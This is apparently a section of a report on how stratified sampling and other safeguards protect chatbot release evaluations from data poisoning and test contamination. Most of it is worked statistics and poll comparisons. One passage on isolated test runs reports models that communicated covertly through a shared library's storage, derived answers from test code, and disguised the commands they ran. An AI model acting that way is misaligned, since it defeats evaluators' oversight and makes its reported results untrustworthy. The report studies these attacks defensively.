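Stratified sampling assumes that the pool is an accurate record of the use the developer wants to measure. If the pool leaves out conversations with attachments, stratifying it won't show how the model handles attachments. If the pool contains thousands of messages from one automated account, a larger sample will give a more precise estimate for a pool that still includes them. The developer also calculates the weights by counting items in the pool, so those messages increase the weight of their stratum. Neyman's proof shows how to reduce the effect of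 chance, but it doesn't cover the case where someone has chosen the messages to change the result.

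## Whether stratifying by declared category protects a release decision

Stratified sampling protects a developer from an unlucky draw and from one kind of manipulation. If the developer fixes how much medicine, coding and casual chat each count in the score, an attacker can't reduce one category's share by flooding the others with harmless traffic. But an attacker who can get into a small category may have far more influence than in a simple random sample, and stratifying doesn't help if the model has already seen the test.

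For stratifying to protect a release decision, five things have to be true:

1. The attacker can't change the weights.
2. Every item is in its true category.
3. The items inside each category are clean.
4. The categories cover the uses that matter.
5. The release gate looks at each category.

The attacks below are invented examples. They give results for the whole pool, and a real sample would scatter around these figures.

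### Who controls the weights

Suppose a pool holds 1 million turns, of which 10,000 ask for medical advice. The model fails on 2% of the medical turns and on none of the others, which makes 200 failures, or 20 per 100,000 turns. An attacker who wants the model released then adds 1 million harmless turns in other categories. The pool now has 200 failures in 2 million turns, so a simple random sample gives about 10 failures per 100,000.

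Fixed weights stop this attack. Medical advice made up 1% of the original pool, and if the developer keeps its weight at 1%, the score is 1% of 2%, which is still 20 per 100,000. The attacker could add any number of harmless turns to other categories without changing the score.

Ordinary stratified sampling doesn't have this protection, because it takes the weights from the pool. After the flood, medical advice makes up only 0.5% of the pool. A developer that recalculates the weights from this pool gets an estimate of 10 per 100,000, the same as with a simple random sample. So readers can't tell from the description "stratified by category" whether the flood would have worked.

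Pollsters take their weights from a source that respondents can't influence. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, adjusted an online survey of 11,114 American adults to match a government survey on age, sex, education, ethnicity and region. Chatbot developers have no comparable benchmark for what people ask. They can instead use an earlier month's traffic, provided the attacker wasn't active then, or give every category the same weight.

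Fixed category weights keep an attacker from changing the mix, but they also miss real changes in usage. Suppose a health scare brings 100,000 more medical turns from real users, and the model still fails on 2% of them. The true rate is now 2,200 failures in 1.1 million turns, or 200 per 100,000, but the estimate using fixed weights is still 20 per 100,000. The developer eventually has to update the weights, and any fake traffic in the pool will then affect them.

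Calculating the score with both the old and the current weights is a partial answer. After the attacker's flood, the two figures would be 20 and 10, and a gap that large is a reason to find out what changed before releasing the model. The gap alone doesn't show whether an attack or a health scare caused it.

The developer's staff can also change the weights. A team that sees bad medical results might decide that medicine deserves only half its weight. Angulo and colleagues propose a disclosure form on which the developer would state whether it took the categories from the test itself, chose them before scoring, or chose them afterwards. This would make a late change harder to hide, although the form relies on developers to report their own choices.

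### Small categories with large weights

Suppose the attacker wants to block the release and can write 1,000 turns on which the new model always fails. In a simple random sample from a pool of 1 million, these turns raise the failure rate by 0.1 percentage points.

If the developer has 20 categories and gives each one 5% of the score, the attacker can distort the score much more. Suppose one category has only 1,000 genuine turns, all of which the model handles well. If the attacker sends all 1,000 bad turns there, half the category's turns fail. The overall failure rate rises by 2.5 points (half of 5%), which is 25 times the effect on a simple random sample. If the category had kept its original weight of 0.1%, the same attack would have added only 0.05 points.

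In general, if a category has $N_h$ genuine turns, a failure rate of $p_h$ and a weight of $W_h$, then $m$ planted turns that always fail raise the overall rate by

$$\Delta = W_h \cdot \frac{m}{N_h+m}\cdot(1-p_h)$$

The fraction is always below 1, so an attacker who stays within one category can't move the score by more than that category's weight, however many turns they send. This limit is the best argument for fixed weights. If a category counts for 0.1% of the score, an attacker who controls all of it can change the total by at most 0.1 points.

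However, the attacker can instead choose a category with 900,000 genuine turns and a weight of 90%, where the 1,000 bad turns again add about 0.1 points. When genuine failures are rare in every category, the attacker does best by spreading the bad turns in proportion to the categories' sizes, which has the same effect as attacking a simple random sample. Weights fixed at the categories' original shares therefore neither weaken nor strengthen a well-planned attack of this kind. Equal weights strengthen it if any category is small.

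A developer may have a good reason to give a rare category a large weight, since one dangerous answer about poisons can matter more than a hundred rude ones. But the large weight also makes that category a better target for an attacker. In the example, the first few planted turns each count about 50 times as much as they would in a simple random sample.

### False declarations

In the dilution example, fixed weights worked because the harmless turns were in other categories. If senders declare their own categories, the attacker can label those turns "medical" instead. The table shows the number of failures per 100,000 turns that the developer would calculate.

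| What the attacker adds | Simple random sample, or weights recounted from the pool | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 20 |
| 1 million harmless turns with true labels | 10 | 20 |
| 1 million harmless turns labelled "medical" | 10 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 harmless turns labelled "medical" | 19.8 | 10 |

With fixed weights, an attacker can halve the measured failure rate by adding 10,000 mislabelled turns. Achieving the same effect with a simple random sample takes a million. The developer would probably notice a million extra turns, which would double its traffic, but might well overlook 10,000, an increase of 1%.

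False labels also make it easier to capture a small category. The attacker can use any request that the new model handles badly, not just medical or legal ones, and label it as the category with the most weight relative to its size. A thousand such creative-writing requests would hardly matter among hundreds of thousands of real ones, but under the false label they could add the full 2.5 points.

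Genuine traffic can also carry false labels. Suppose customers label 100 of the 200 failing medical requests as general chat. The overall failure rate stays at about 20 per 100,000, because the failures still count in their new category. But the failure rate for medicine appears to fall from 2% to 1%, which could let the model pass a release gate for medical advice.

Sorting items into the wrong groups doesn't normally bias a stratified estimate. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) makes this argument for software that sorts online comments before people check a sample from each group. But the argument holds only when each group's weight comes from counting the items the sorter put in it, because the weights then include any misplaced items. If the weights come from another source, they don't adjust for misplaced items, and the estimate can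 be biased.

The evaluator can assign the categories itself instead of trusting the sender. This stops an attacker from labeling a greeting "medical", but the attacker can dilute the medical category just as well by sending thousands of easy questions that really are medical, such as what a normal resting heart rate is.

Some research avoids the problem because the labels are true by construction. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses audit samples split evenly between two groups, whatever the groups' real shares. Unlike a developer working with traffic from strangers, the researchers know which group every item belongs to because they generated the data themselves.

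### How false declarations affect polls

The closest real-world evidence comes from opt-in online polls, where people sign up to take surveys for small rewards. Some, whom Mercer calls bogus respondents, answer carelessly or dishonestly to finish quickly. They claim to be under 30 or Hispanic more often than other respondents do, and many of these claims are probably false. Researchers particularly want to hear from these two groups, so claiming to belong to one may qualify a person for more surveys. Surveys also often ask about Hispanic ethnicity as a yes/no question, and bogus respondents tend to answer yes to everything.

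Population weights can't correct for people who falsely claim to be Hispanic, because those people count towards the Hispanic share. In Mercer's survey, 7% of all adults and 13% of those who said they were Hispanic answered yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions, which an honest person is unlikely to do. A 2023 comparison that Mercer cites found average errors nearly twice as large for young and Hispanic adults as for the whole population.

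In another opt-in survey, Pew Research Center asked people whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Almost no Americans have one, but 24% of the respondents who claimed to be Hispanic said yes, compared with 2% of the others.

People misstate their group for other reasons too. *Family Characteristics, Transgender Identity and Emotional Symptoms in Adolescence* notes that some teenagers pretend to belong to a minority and exaggerate their problems. This makes the minority look larger and more troubled than it is.

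Bogus respondents want a reward or a laugh and generally don't care what the survey finds, so their false answers aren't poisoning. But the polls show that weights from outside the sample fail when people lie about their category, and that false claims can be concentrated in small groups. Someone trying to produce a particular result could choose the group and the answers more carefully than bogus respondents do.

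Automation could make such lies easy to produce. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) reports Westwood's finding that AI agents can complete online surveys coherently and evade nearly all existing methods of detection. It isn't clear how often this happens. In a study described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies contained text that a machine had probably written, compared with around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth company. The survey firm Prolific built the detection tool and paid for the study. If chatbot traffic varies as much between sources, one badly protected app could supply most of the fake turns in a category.

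### Cleaning the categories

A developer could reply that it will remove the fakes before calculating the score. Mercer tested three ways of doing this in the survey:

- Trap questions asked about things that almost nobody has done, such as visiting the International Space Station. One respondent in ten claimed to have been there.
- A commercial prescreening system checked for careless answers, pasted text and suspicious devices.
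- Voter-file matching kept only people whose name and address matched a national database of voters.

The last two columns of the table show signs of careless answering among the people who remained. The effect of answer order is how much more often people chose an option when it came first in the list.

| Screening method | Respondents removed | Said yes to 10 or more of 15 questions | Average effect of answer order |
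|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% | 7 points |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 3 points |
| Prescreening | 48% | 2% | 4 points |
| Voter-file matching | 64% | 12% | 9 points |

Trap questions and prescreening reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Voter-file matching made the data worse because about half the respondents refused to give their name and address, and those who refused were mostly genuine. Only 3% of them answered yes to at least 10 of the 15 questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Some bogus respondents also gave details that matched a real voter. A developer that tested only on conversations from verified accounts could make its data worse in the same way if its more careful users avoid verification.

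Even a good filter leaves an attacker with considerable influence over a small category that has a large weight. In the category with 1,000 genuine and 1,000 planted turns and a weight of 5%, a filter might catch 90% of the planted turns and wrongly remove half the genuine ones. The 100 planted turns that remain would be a sixth of the category and would add 0.8 percentage points to the overall failure rate. That is a third of the effect of the planted turns without the filter, and eight times the effect all 1,000 would have had on an unfiltered simple random sample.

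### Uses that no category covers

A developer writes its list of categories before the test, and under fixed weights a use that isn't on the list doesn't count toward the result. Anything the developer leaves out of the pool, such as conversations with attachments, doesn't count either.

Williams and colleagues recommend stratified sampling to find rare failures, but add that it wouldn't be enough if a new model could do things that old conversations wouldn't prompt it to do. For example, a model newly able to make bank transfers may fail in ways that no category of last month's traffic would reveal.

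Most lists could include an "other" category so that every conversation has a place, but a serious problem can easily go unnoticed there. Suppose "other" contains 100,000 turns, and 500 of them come from a new use in which the model fails 40% of the time. Those 200 failures are 0.2% of the category. If the developer tests 100 turns from it, there is about an 18% chance of seeing at least one of these failures, and one that turns up will look like an isolated mistake.

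More detailed categories would separate the new use from the rest, if somebody thought to list it. *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) combines several attributes, such as topic, difficulty, length and type of reasoning, and guarantees every combination the same minimum number of items, so minor uses don't disappear from the test. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten topics, five levels of difficulty and four lengths make 200 combinations, so a test of 1,000 items has only five for each. Five items are enough to say the test covered a combination, but far too few to judge how well the model handles it.

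### One gate or many

Stratifying can't protect users in a small category if the gate checks only the overall score. If the model's failure rate on medical advice rose from 2% to 10%, the overall rate in the example would rise from 0.02% to 0.1%. A gate that allowed 0.5% overall would let the model through.

A good overall figure can also hide errors that cancel out. Before screening, Mercer's survey had Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied at 48% in the 2024 presidential election, within two points of each one's real share. After screening, Harris led by 3, 6 or 7 points, depending on which of the three methods was used. Genuine respondents leaned towards Harris, but bogus respondents had hidden this by often claiming to have voted for the winner.

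Outsiders often can't check the categories. Angulo and colleagues examined 38 system cards, papers and evaluation reports and judged that only 39% fully reported scores by category. That figure is rough, because their two coders gave the same rating just 45% of the time.

Separate gates for each category would solve the problem of a hidden failure, but they need far more test items. If a developer tests $n$ items and sees no failures, the highest failure rate still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, comes from

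$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{which gives}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a test of 100 items finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 3%. The medical category, with its 2% failure rate, would show no failures in 13% of such tests. Showing that a category's failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 items with no failures, or about 60,000 across 20 categories.

Separate gates also produce more false alarms. If each of 20 independent checks has a 5% chance of failing a model that is no worse than before, the chance of at least one false alarm is

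$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

A rule that blocks a release when any check fails would block about two out of three acceptable models if the checks were independent. In practice, they may not be. If one faulty grader causes errors in every category, false alarms tend to occur in the same releases, and more releases have none.

The usual way to limit false alarms across 20 categories is to require stronger evidence before each check raises one. If each check has a 0.25% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one across all 20 is about 5%. But the checks then miss more real problems. Suppose a category's failure rate rises from an acceptable 2% to 3%, and the developer tests 1,000 items from it. A check with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch the increase about 67% of the time, but one with a 0.25% rate would catch it only about 26% of the time.

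Williams and colleagues lost less sensitivity in this way when they looked for new types of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. Dividing a total allowed error of 5% among up to ten possible new types raised the lowest rate they could rule out from about 2.2 to 2.9 per 100,000 turns. They had around 700,000 conversations, and few categories of use would have that many.

A better compromise is for the developer to use the looser check first, draw 1,000 fresh items for any category that fails, and block the release only if that category fails again. The chance of a false alarm across 20 categories is again about 5%, but the developer would catch the rise from 2% to 3% about 45% of the time. An acceptable model fails only one of the first checks on average, so retesting doesn't need many more items. However, retesting helps only with errors due to chance. If the category is poisoned, the fresh items come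 from the same poisoned pool, and it will probably fail again.

Separate gates also make it easier for an attacker to block a release. In a category with 1,000 genuine turns, an attacker needs only 31 turns that always fail to push the failure rate to 3%. In the whole pool of 1 million, those turns would add about 3 failures per 100,000. A reviewer would probably read the failures before cancelling a launch and might find 31 strange requests suspicious, but separate gates depend on that reviewer noticing the attack.

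A 2023 opt-in poll for *The Economist* reported an alarming result about a small group, that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) explains that the figure made international news and was almost certainly wrong. Bogus respondents in such polls often claim to be young.

### Why stratifying doesn't remove contamination

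Stratifying a test by declared category doesn't change what the model has already learned about the test items. Suppose a developer has trained a model on 40% of March's conversations in every category and also draws its test from March. On average, the model will have trained on 40% of the test items in each category. Combining the 20 inflated category scores produces an inflated overall score, however the categories are weighted.

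Angulo and colleagues don't list stratifying as a remedy for any of their five types of contamination. Apartsin and Aperstein describe their stratified tests as resistant to contamination, but the resistance comes from writing new questions for every run, not from the categories, which determine what the questions are about.

A developer could use conversation identifiers to sort test conversations into two categories, those in the training data and those not in it. Comparing the two scores would be informative. But to get an uncontaminated result, the developer would have to give the first category a weight of zero, which amounts to removing those conversations from the test.

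Scores by category can make contamination easier to notice. Suppose a test has 20 categories of 100 items each, and the answers to one category have leaked. The model's score in that category rises from 70% to 95%, but its overall score rises by only 1.25 points, about as much as it could vary by chance. The 25-point rise is about five times the standard error of the category's score, so it would stand out against the previous model's results.

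If a leak covers all categories equally, no category's score will stand out. A sudden rise in one category can also be real progress, since developers often work on one skill at a time. Some leaks raise scores gradually, as happened with Soofi S's GPQA score. An unusual category score is a reason to test the model on new questions about the same subject, which are the only way to tell whether it has learned the subject or just the test questions.

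*CleanScore* (2026), a method for auditing published tests without access to the training data, recommends sampling separately by subject and difficulty. For item-level results that range from −1 to 1, it proves that the weighted estimate is within

$$\sqrt{2\log(2/\alpha)\sum_h \frac{W_h^2}{n_h}}$$

of the true value with probability of at least $1-\alpha$. With 20 equal categories, 100 items in each and 95% confidence, the limit is about 6 percentage points for the whole test. For a single category of 100 items, it is about 27 points. The formula covers the worst case, so real errors are usually smaller. But an audit that is precise enough to judge a whole test may be much too small to say which category leaked.

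*CleanScore* also says that an auditor who wants to sample more items from the categories with the most variable results should use a pilot to decide this before seeing the final results. Otherwise the auditor could keep sampling the categories where results look suspicious, or avoid them.

### Whether anyone has tested it

A brief search of computer-science preprints, medical papers and survey research found no experiment comparing how much an attack damages a stratified sample with how much it damages a simple random one. The search didn't separately cover research on recommender systems or fraud detection, where such experiments may exist. For now, the arguments for and against stratifying as a defence depend on arithmetic and pollsters' experience.

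Related work on recommender systems concentrates on detecting fake data. *Data Leverage* (2020), which examines how the public can put pressure on technology companies, lists false profile information as one way users can poison data. It also mentions systems that counter "shilling", the posting of fake reviews to promote or damage a product, by detecting and removing the reviews. It warns that attackers may be able to poison these detection systems too.

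Studies that compare sampling methods usually measure their accuracy when nobody interferes. *You Get What You Sample* (2026) tested several ways of choosing websites for security research from a ranked list of 500,000. Stratified and simple random samples both had a typical error below 0.3 on the study's scale, compared with 2.6 for a sample of only the top-ranked sites. Estimates from the stratified samples were too high about as often as they were too low. These results support stratifying for accuracy, but they don't show what would happen if a site's owner tried to distort the estimate.

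Some theoretical work does include an adversary. *Self-Balancing Sequential Sampling* (2026) studies methods that correct imbalances between groups during sampling, including one that picks a category and then a member of it. Balancing the sample faster makes the next draw easier for an adversary to guess. The adversary predicts draws but apparently doesn't add anything to the pool.

*The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (2019) describes an attack in which an adversary supplies items one at a time and sees whether the sampler keeps each one. The adversary makes all later items larger than any item the sampler keeps and smaller than any it rejects. The sample ends up containing the smallest values in the whole stream, even though the sampler chose at random. The attack requires an enormous range of possible values, and the adversary must see every choice immediately. The proof doesn't involve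 strata. An attacker can't adapt to the sampler's choices in this way if the developer draws its sample after collection has ended and keeps the selection secret.

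## Other safeguards and what each one stops

Stratifying doesn't remove contamination and stops only some kinds of poisoning, so a developer needs other safeguards too. Researchers have tested several of these against contamination, but the figures for poisoning safeguards come mostly from invented examples.

### Keeping test accounts and dates out of training

A developer can choose 2% of its accounts at random, never train on their conversations, and draw every test from those conversations. This keeps test conversations out of the model's training data. Because these users were chosen at random, they should send much the same mix of requests as everyone else. That isn't true if the developer instead draws tests from whichever users it hasn't already trained on.

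The test conversations should also be more recent than the training data. If a riddle goes viral in March, people with test accounts and people with ordinary accounts will both send it that month. If a model is then trained on March conversations from ordinary accounts and tested on March conversations from test accounts, the riddle will be in both its training data and its test.

This safeguard gives up 2% of the training conversations and leaves a smaller pool for testing. Some information still gets through, because a person may have two accounts, and thousands of people may paste in the same exam question. Engineers may also read the failures in a test and adjust the model until it passes. The developer can limit this by retiring each test conversation once staff have read it.

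### Removing near-duplicates

Reserving accounts doesn't keep public tests out of training, so model developers search their training data for copies of test items. *K2-Horizon*'s developers looked for matching runs of eight words or word pieces. They checked for 208 tests but removed matches only for the 18 whose results they report, so people who run the model on the other 190 can't assume that those questions were removed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on another model, describes removing a training document if it contains at least 30% of a test item's 13-token sequences. Measuring the share of the test item, rather than of the document, catches a question inside a long web page.

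Filters that accept looser matches find more duplicates but can also delete useful training data. *What Should We Remove?* (Xin, 2026) compared eight filters on 16 public collections of mathematics problems, about 1.67 million items in total. Two reviewers, who didn't know the filters' decisions, judged whether 594 pairs of training and test problems matched. The table shows how five of the filters performed on the 146 pairs that Xin set aside for the final comparison.

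| Filter | Flagged pairs that really matched | Real matches found | Items removed from the full collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 100% | 7% | 82 |
| Exact match or shared wording | 70% | 30% | 1,021 |
| The same, plus similar meaning (strict, 0.95) | 82% | 63% | 1,491 |
| The same, plus similar meaning (loose, 0.80) | 16% | 99% | 16,067 |
| Language model judges the likely matches | 98% | 98% | 1,314 |

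The language model did best, but the 98% in the third column covers only matches among pairs that the search software had picked out, so it doesn't count duplicates the software missed.

In a separate check, the loose filter removed 59 sampled problems, and the reviewers judged that 52 were not duplicates. That result depends on the definition of a duplicate. Xin counts a problem with the same template and different numbers as a different problem, and therefore counts its removal as a mistake. Spiesberger and colleagues would call it a duplicate if learning to solve it were enough to solve the test item. By their definition, some of the 52 removals may have been correct.

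The definition also helps explain why standard filters worked so poorly for Spiesberger and colleagues. Together, all the filters they tried removed only 10.9% of the matching pairs for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. Many of these pairs share a method but little wording.

### New and private test items

Using new test items removes the need to search for duplicates. Chen and colleagues describe three ways to get them: collecting questions that appeared after a model's training data ended, filling in templates by rule, and having a language model write them. LiveBench, for example, takes questions from recent sources such as the past year's mathematics competitions. But competitions sometimes reuse old problems, and people have to keep collecting and checking new ones.

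Templates take less work but can run out of new versions. If a template has 1,000 versions and each test uses 100 at random, two tests will share about 10. After ten published tests, about 65% of the versions will have appeared. Chen and colleagues propose measuring this overlap, whether the answers are correct, and whether the difficulty stays stable. If the new items are harder, a lower score on them doesn't prove that the old score was inflated.

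Language models can write more varied questions, but they also make mistakes. Human reviewers found that about 10% of the items in LatestEval, a reading test written partly by a language model, couldn't be answered or didn't match their source. Apartsin and Aperstein use a group of models to write, answer and score a new test for each run. None of their items matched a question in the five public tests they checked word for word, but the items may still follow familiar patterns.

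Outsiders can't poison a test written from scratch, because none of its items come from user traffic. For the same reason, the test can't measure how often a failure occurs in real use.

Developers can also keep a test private, commonly by encrypting it, withholding the answers, or inserting a canary string, a unique piece of text that marks the file as test material. A canary helps only if model developers look for it and remove the file, so it won't stop someone who wants to cheat. Withholding the answers makes it harder for outsiders to find errors in the answer key.

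Keeping a test private protects it less when it is built from usage data, because the developer already has the conversations. The developer also needs to keep the test items away from the people who train the model.

### Isolated test runs

Private or new items don't help if the model finds the answers during the test. Angulo and colleagues distinguish three ways this might happen. The model might find the answers inside the test environment (for example, in a program's version history), find them on the open web, or break out of the environment to reach them. Removing leftover files deals with the first case, and cutting off the network deals with the second. Staff can then read the transcripts to see how the model reached its answers.

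The attack by OpenAI's models in July 2026 showed the limits of these precautions. Investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research examined the transcripts. According to Angulo and colleagues' summary, the models were supposed to be isolated from one another but communicated through the storage of a shared software library. The models also worked out how the test generated its answers, which isolation could not have prevented because anyone could have done so from the test's published code.

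Some models also made it look as if they had run different commands from the ones they actually ran. The investigators estimated that this happened in more than 7% of the transcripts they studied. The cases they found were obvious, but a model that concealed the switch well would have left no evidence in the transcript.

Angulo and colleagues recommend collecting evidence that the model can't edit, such as a record of network traffic kept outside the test environment. They also suggest planting a canary in the answer key to expose a model that copies from it. These measures detect a breakout but don't prevent it.

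Isolation also makes a test of ordinary use less realistic if the product includes web search.

### Limits per account and identity checks

Capping the number of turns each account can contribute to the pool stops one busy account from dominating it. The cap is especially important if the developer tests only on reserved accounts. In a pool of 1 million turns, 1,000 bad turns from an attacker's account make up about 0.1%. If the developer draws only on the 2% of accounts it has reserved, the attacker's account will probably not be among them, but if it is, its turns make up about 5% of the test pool.

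However, a limit hides real problems among heavy users. Suppose 100,000 people send 9 turns each, and the model fails on 0.01% of those turns. Another 100 people send 1,000 turns each, and the model fails on 1% of theirs. The table shows how many failures per 100,000 turns the developer would calculate.

| Traffic | No limit | At most 10 turns per account |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine users only | 109 | 11 |
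| Plus one account sending 1,000 failing turns | 209 | 12 |
| Plus 100 accounts sending 10 failing turns each | 209 | 122 |

The limit almost completely stops the attacker with one account, but not the attacker with 100. It also removes about nine tenths of the genuine failure rate, because most of the failures happened to heavy users. Calculating the rate with and without the limit would show the developer that most failures come from a few accounts, and staff could then read those conversations.

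Identity checks make extra accounts more expensive. If each verified account costs an attacker $5, the 100 accounts in the table cost $500. Halving the measured rate with harmless traffic under the same limit would take about 90,000 accounts, which would cost about $450,000. Together, the two safeguards work well against dilution but only modestly against injected failures.

Provenance checks look at where a message came from, such as the app that sent it, the age of the account, and whether many accounts share a device or payment card. They can expose a clumsy attack, but an attacker can buy or steal old accounts. Strict checks also drive away honest people, as happened when pollsters asked respondents for a name and address to match against voter records.

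### Secret and delayed sampling windows

If attackers know the test will use the two weeks before a launch, they can send all their messages then. Suppose the developer instead waits until it has half a year of traffic, then secretly picks one of the 13 fortnights at random. An attacker who sends 1,000 messages in a single fortnight has a 1 in 13 chance of choosing the right one. Spreading the messages evenly puts about 77 in each fortnight. To be sure of having 1,000 in the chosen fortnight, the attacker has to send 1,000 in every fortnight, or 13,000 in total.

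That is a serious obstacle to dilution, which already takes huge amounts of traffic, but someone injecting failures may still be able to send 13,000 messages. The developer also loses accuracy, because the chosen fortnight may be almost six months old, and Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent traffic.

A short delay is easier. If the developer waits two weeks before drawing the sample, its abuse team has time to find fake accounts and remove their messages. The team should keep messages from genuine abusers who will probably return.

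Secrecy also means the developer could try several fortnights of usage data and report the one with the best result. The developer can rule this out by choosing the fortnight at random and registering the choice with an outside evaluator before scoring anything.

### A recruited panel of users

A developer could pay an outside firm to recruit a panel of people at random and, with their permission, record how they use the chatbot. The panel would serve as a benchmark for the main pool of usage data, as a government survey does for pollsters. Because the firm would choose the participants at random, an attacker able to flood the main pool couldn't volunteer for the panel.

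Suppose a panel of 2,000 people sends 50 turns each in a month, and 1% of those 100,000 turns are about medicine. The standard error of that 1% is about 0.03 percentage points, or somewhat more because each person sends many turns. If only 0.5% of the main pool were about medicine, the developer would know something was wrong. The developer could also use the panel to set category weights for a stratified test, provided it sorts both sets of conversations the same way.

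The panel is too small to check rare failures. At the rates measured for GPT-5.2, it would contain about 56 cases of harassment, enough to notice if the main pool showed twice that rate. It would probably contain at most one case of extremism, too few to tell whether someone had doubled that rate in the main pool.

Recruitment is expensive, and people with embarrassing or criminal uses are likely to refuse or behave differently when someone is recording them. WildChat is a free alternative for outside researchers, but its contributors chose to take part, so it doesn't offer the same protection.

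### Robust averages

Statisticians have ways of averaging data that a few extreme values can't distort. For a trimmed mean, the developer sorts the $n$ results as $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(n)}$, drops the $k$ lowest and $k$ highest, and averages the rest:

$$\bar{x}_{\text{trim}} = \frac{1}{n-2k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{n-k} x_{(i)}$$

Dropping extreme values before averaging works well for measuring typical quality or length. Suppose 995 replies average 300 words, and an attacker's five prompts make the model write 100,000 words each. The ordinary average rises to about 800 words. Dropping the longest and shortest 1% of replies brings it back to about 300.

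Trimming doesn't work for rare failures, because they are the extreme values that the developer wants to count. If a model fails on 20 of 100,000 turns, trimming the worst 1% removes 1,000 turns, including all 20 failures, and the trimmed failure rate is zero. It would still be zero if the model failed on 1,000 turns, so a model could fail 50 times as often without changing its score.

The median of means has a similar weakness. The developer splits the items into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages. With 50 groups, 20 failures can affect at most 20 of them, so at least 30 groups average zero and the median is zero. With 10 groups, each contains about two failures, and the median is close to the true rate. But if the developer forms the groups at random, an attacker's 1,000 failing turns will spread across all 10 and raise the median too.

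Putting all of an account's turns in the same group limits an attacker with one account to distorting one group. An attacker with 100 accounts would still reach nearly every group. For rare failures, it is better to keep every case and record how many accounts the cases came from, because 20 failures from 20 unrelated accounts are more worrying than 20 from one.

### Checking the forecast after release

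Comparing a recorded forecast with what happens after release can reveal manipulation, but only once people are using the model. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's behaviour from 7 to 21 days after release, so a similar check would finish about three weeks after release.

An unrealistic simulation can cause large forecast errors, as it did for calculator hacking, so a wrong forecast alone isn't good evidence of manipulation. A better test is to compare the released model's replies to old and new conversations in the same environment. If someone had planted messages in the old conversations and then stopped, the failure rates would differ. But GPT-5.4's rates differed by up to about 2.5-fold in that comparison, and nobody has reported an attack. A manipulation that doubled a rate could therefore be mistaken for an ordinary change in what people ask.

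The check fails if the attacker keeps sending messages after the release. It also can't expose a false alarm that led the developer to cancel the release, because the model never has real users. Releasing the model to a small share of users first would help in that case and would limit the harm if the forecast was too low.

### Disclosing how a score came about

All these safeguards depend on choices that outsiders can't see. Angulo and colleagues propose that developers publish a short form with every score. It has four fields:

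- **Strata:** the score for each category, the number of items in it, and who chose the categories.
- **Elicitation budget:** how hard the testers tried to get a good result, including the software around the model, the computing budget and the number of attempts.
- **Contamination controls:** whether the developer controlled for each of the five types of contamination.
- **Regeneration:** whether anyone can produce new items by the same method.

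For each type of contamination, the developer enters "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable". The "unknown" option matters because an outside evaluator usually can't inspect a company's training data. It also lets readers distinguish a question the evaluator couldn't answer from one nobody asked.

Angulo and colleagues used these fields to audit 41 documents and based their results on 38: 12 system cards, 19 research papers that introduce tests, and 7 reports by outside evaluators. Only 13% fully reported the elicitation budget, although 92% mentioned some part of it. No document addressed all five types of contamination. No system card fully reported any field for the score the coders examined, perhaps because a system card covers dozens of tests in limited space.

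These percentages are uncertain because the two coders often disagreed. Their agreement ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 depending on the question, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. One of the coders later repeated some of the work, and agreement with the earlier ratings was 0.84. The lowest scores are partly due to questions where almost every answer was "absent", which makes this measure unreliable. That doesn't explain the score of 0.18 for whether a document had reported its strata. One of the form's designers settled the disagreements, so the final figures aren't fully independent.

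The form makes missing information easier to notice, but it can't prevent a false statement. It also has no field for poisoning. For a test built from usage data, a developer would need to add the dates the data pool covers, the traffic it excluded, any limit on items per account, and how it chose the sample. The form also has no field for how many versions of the model were tested, so a developer could fill it in honestly and still publish only the best version's score.

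### The safeguards compared

In this table, "injected failures" are messages sent to make the model look worse. "False categories" are senders' false statements about the kind of request they are making. "Selective reporting" means the developer publishes only favourable results. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence and examples above, and they apply to each safeguard used alone.

| Safeguard | Direct contamination | Run-time acquisition | Dilution | Injected failures | False categories | Selective reporting |
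|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved accounts and later dates | Mostly | No | No | No | No | No |
| Removing near-duplicates from training data | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| Newly written items | Mostly | Partly | Yes, but can't measure prevalence | Yes, but can't measure prevalence | Yes | No |
| Private test set | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Isolation and transcript review | No | Mostly | No | No | No | No |
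| Limit per account | No | No | Mostly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Identity and provenance checks | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Secret or delayed window | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Only if registered in advance |
| Recruited panel | No | No | Mostly | Common failures only | Partly | No |
| Robust average | No | No | No | Average quality only | No | No |
| Check after release | Partly, late | Partly, late | Late, if the attack stops | Only if the model is released | Late, if the attack stops | Only if the forecast was registered |
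| Disclosure form | Disclosure only | Disclosure only | No | No | No | Partly |
| Stratifying with fixed weights | No | No | Yes, if categories are correct | No; worse in small categories with large weights | No | Only stops later changes to the weights |
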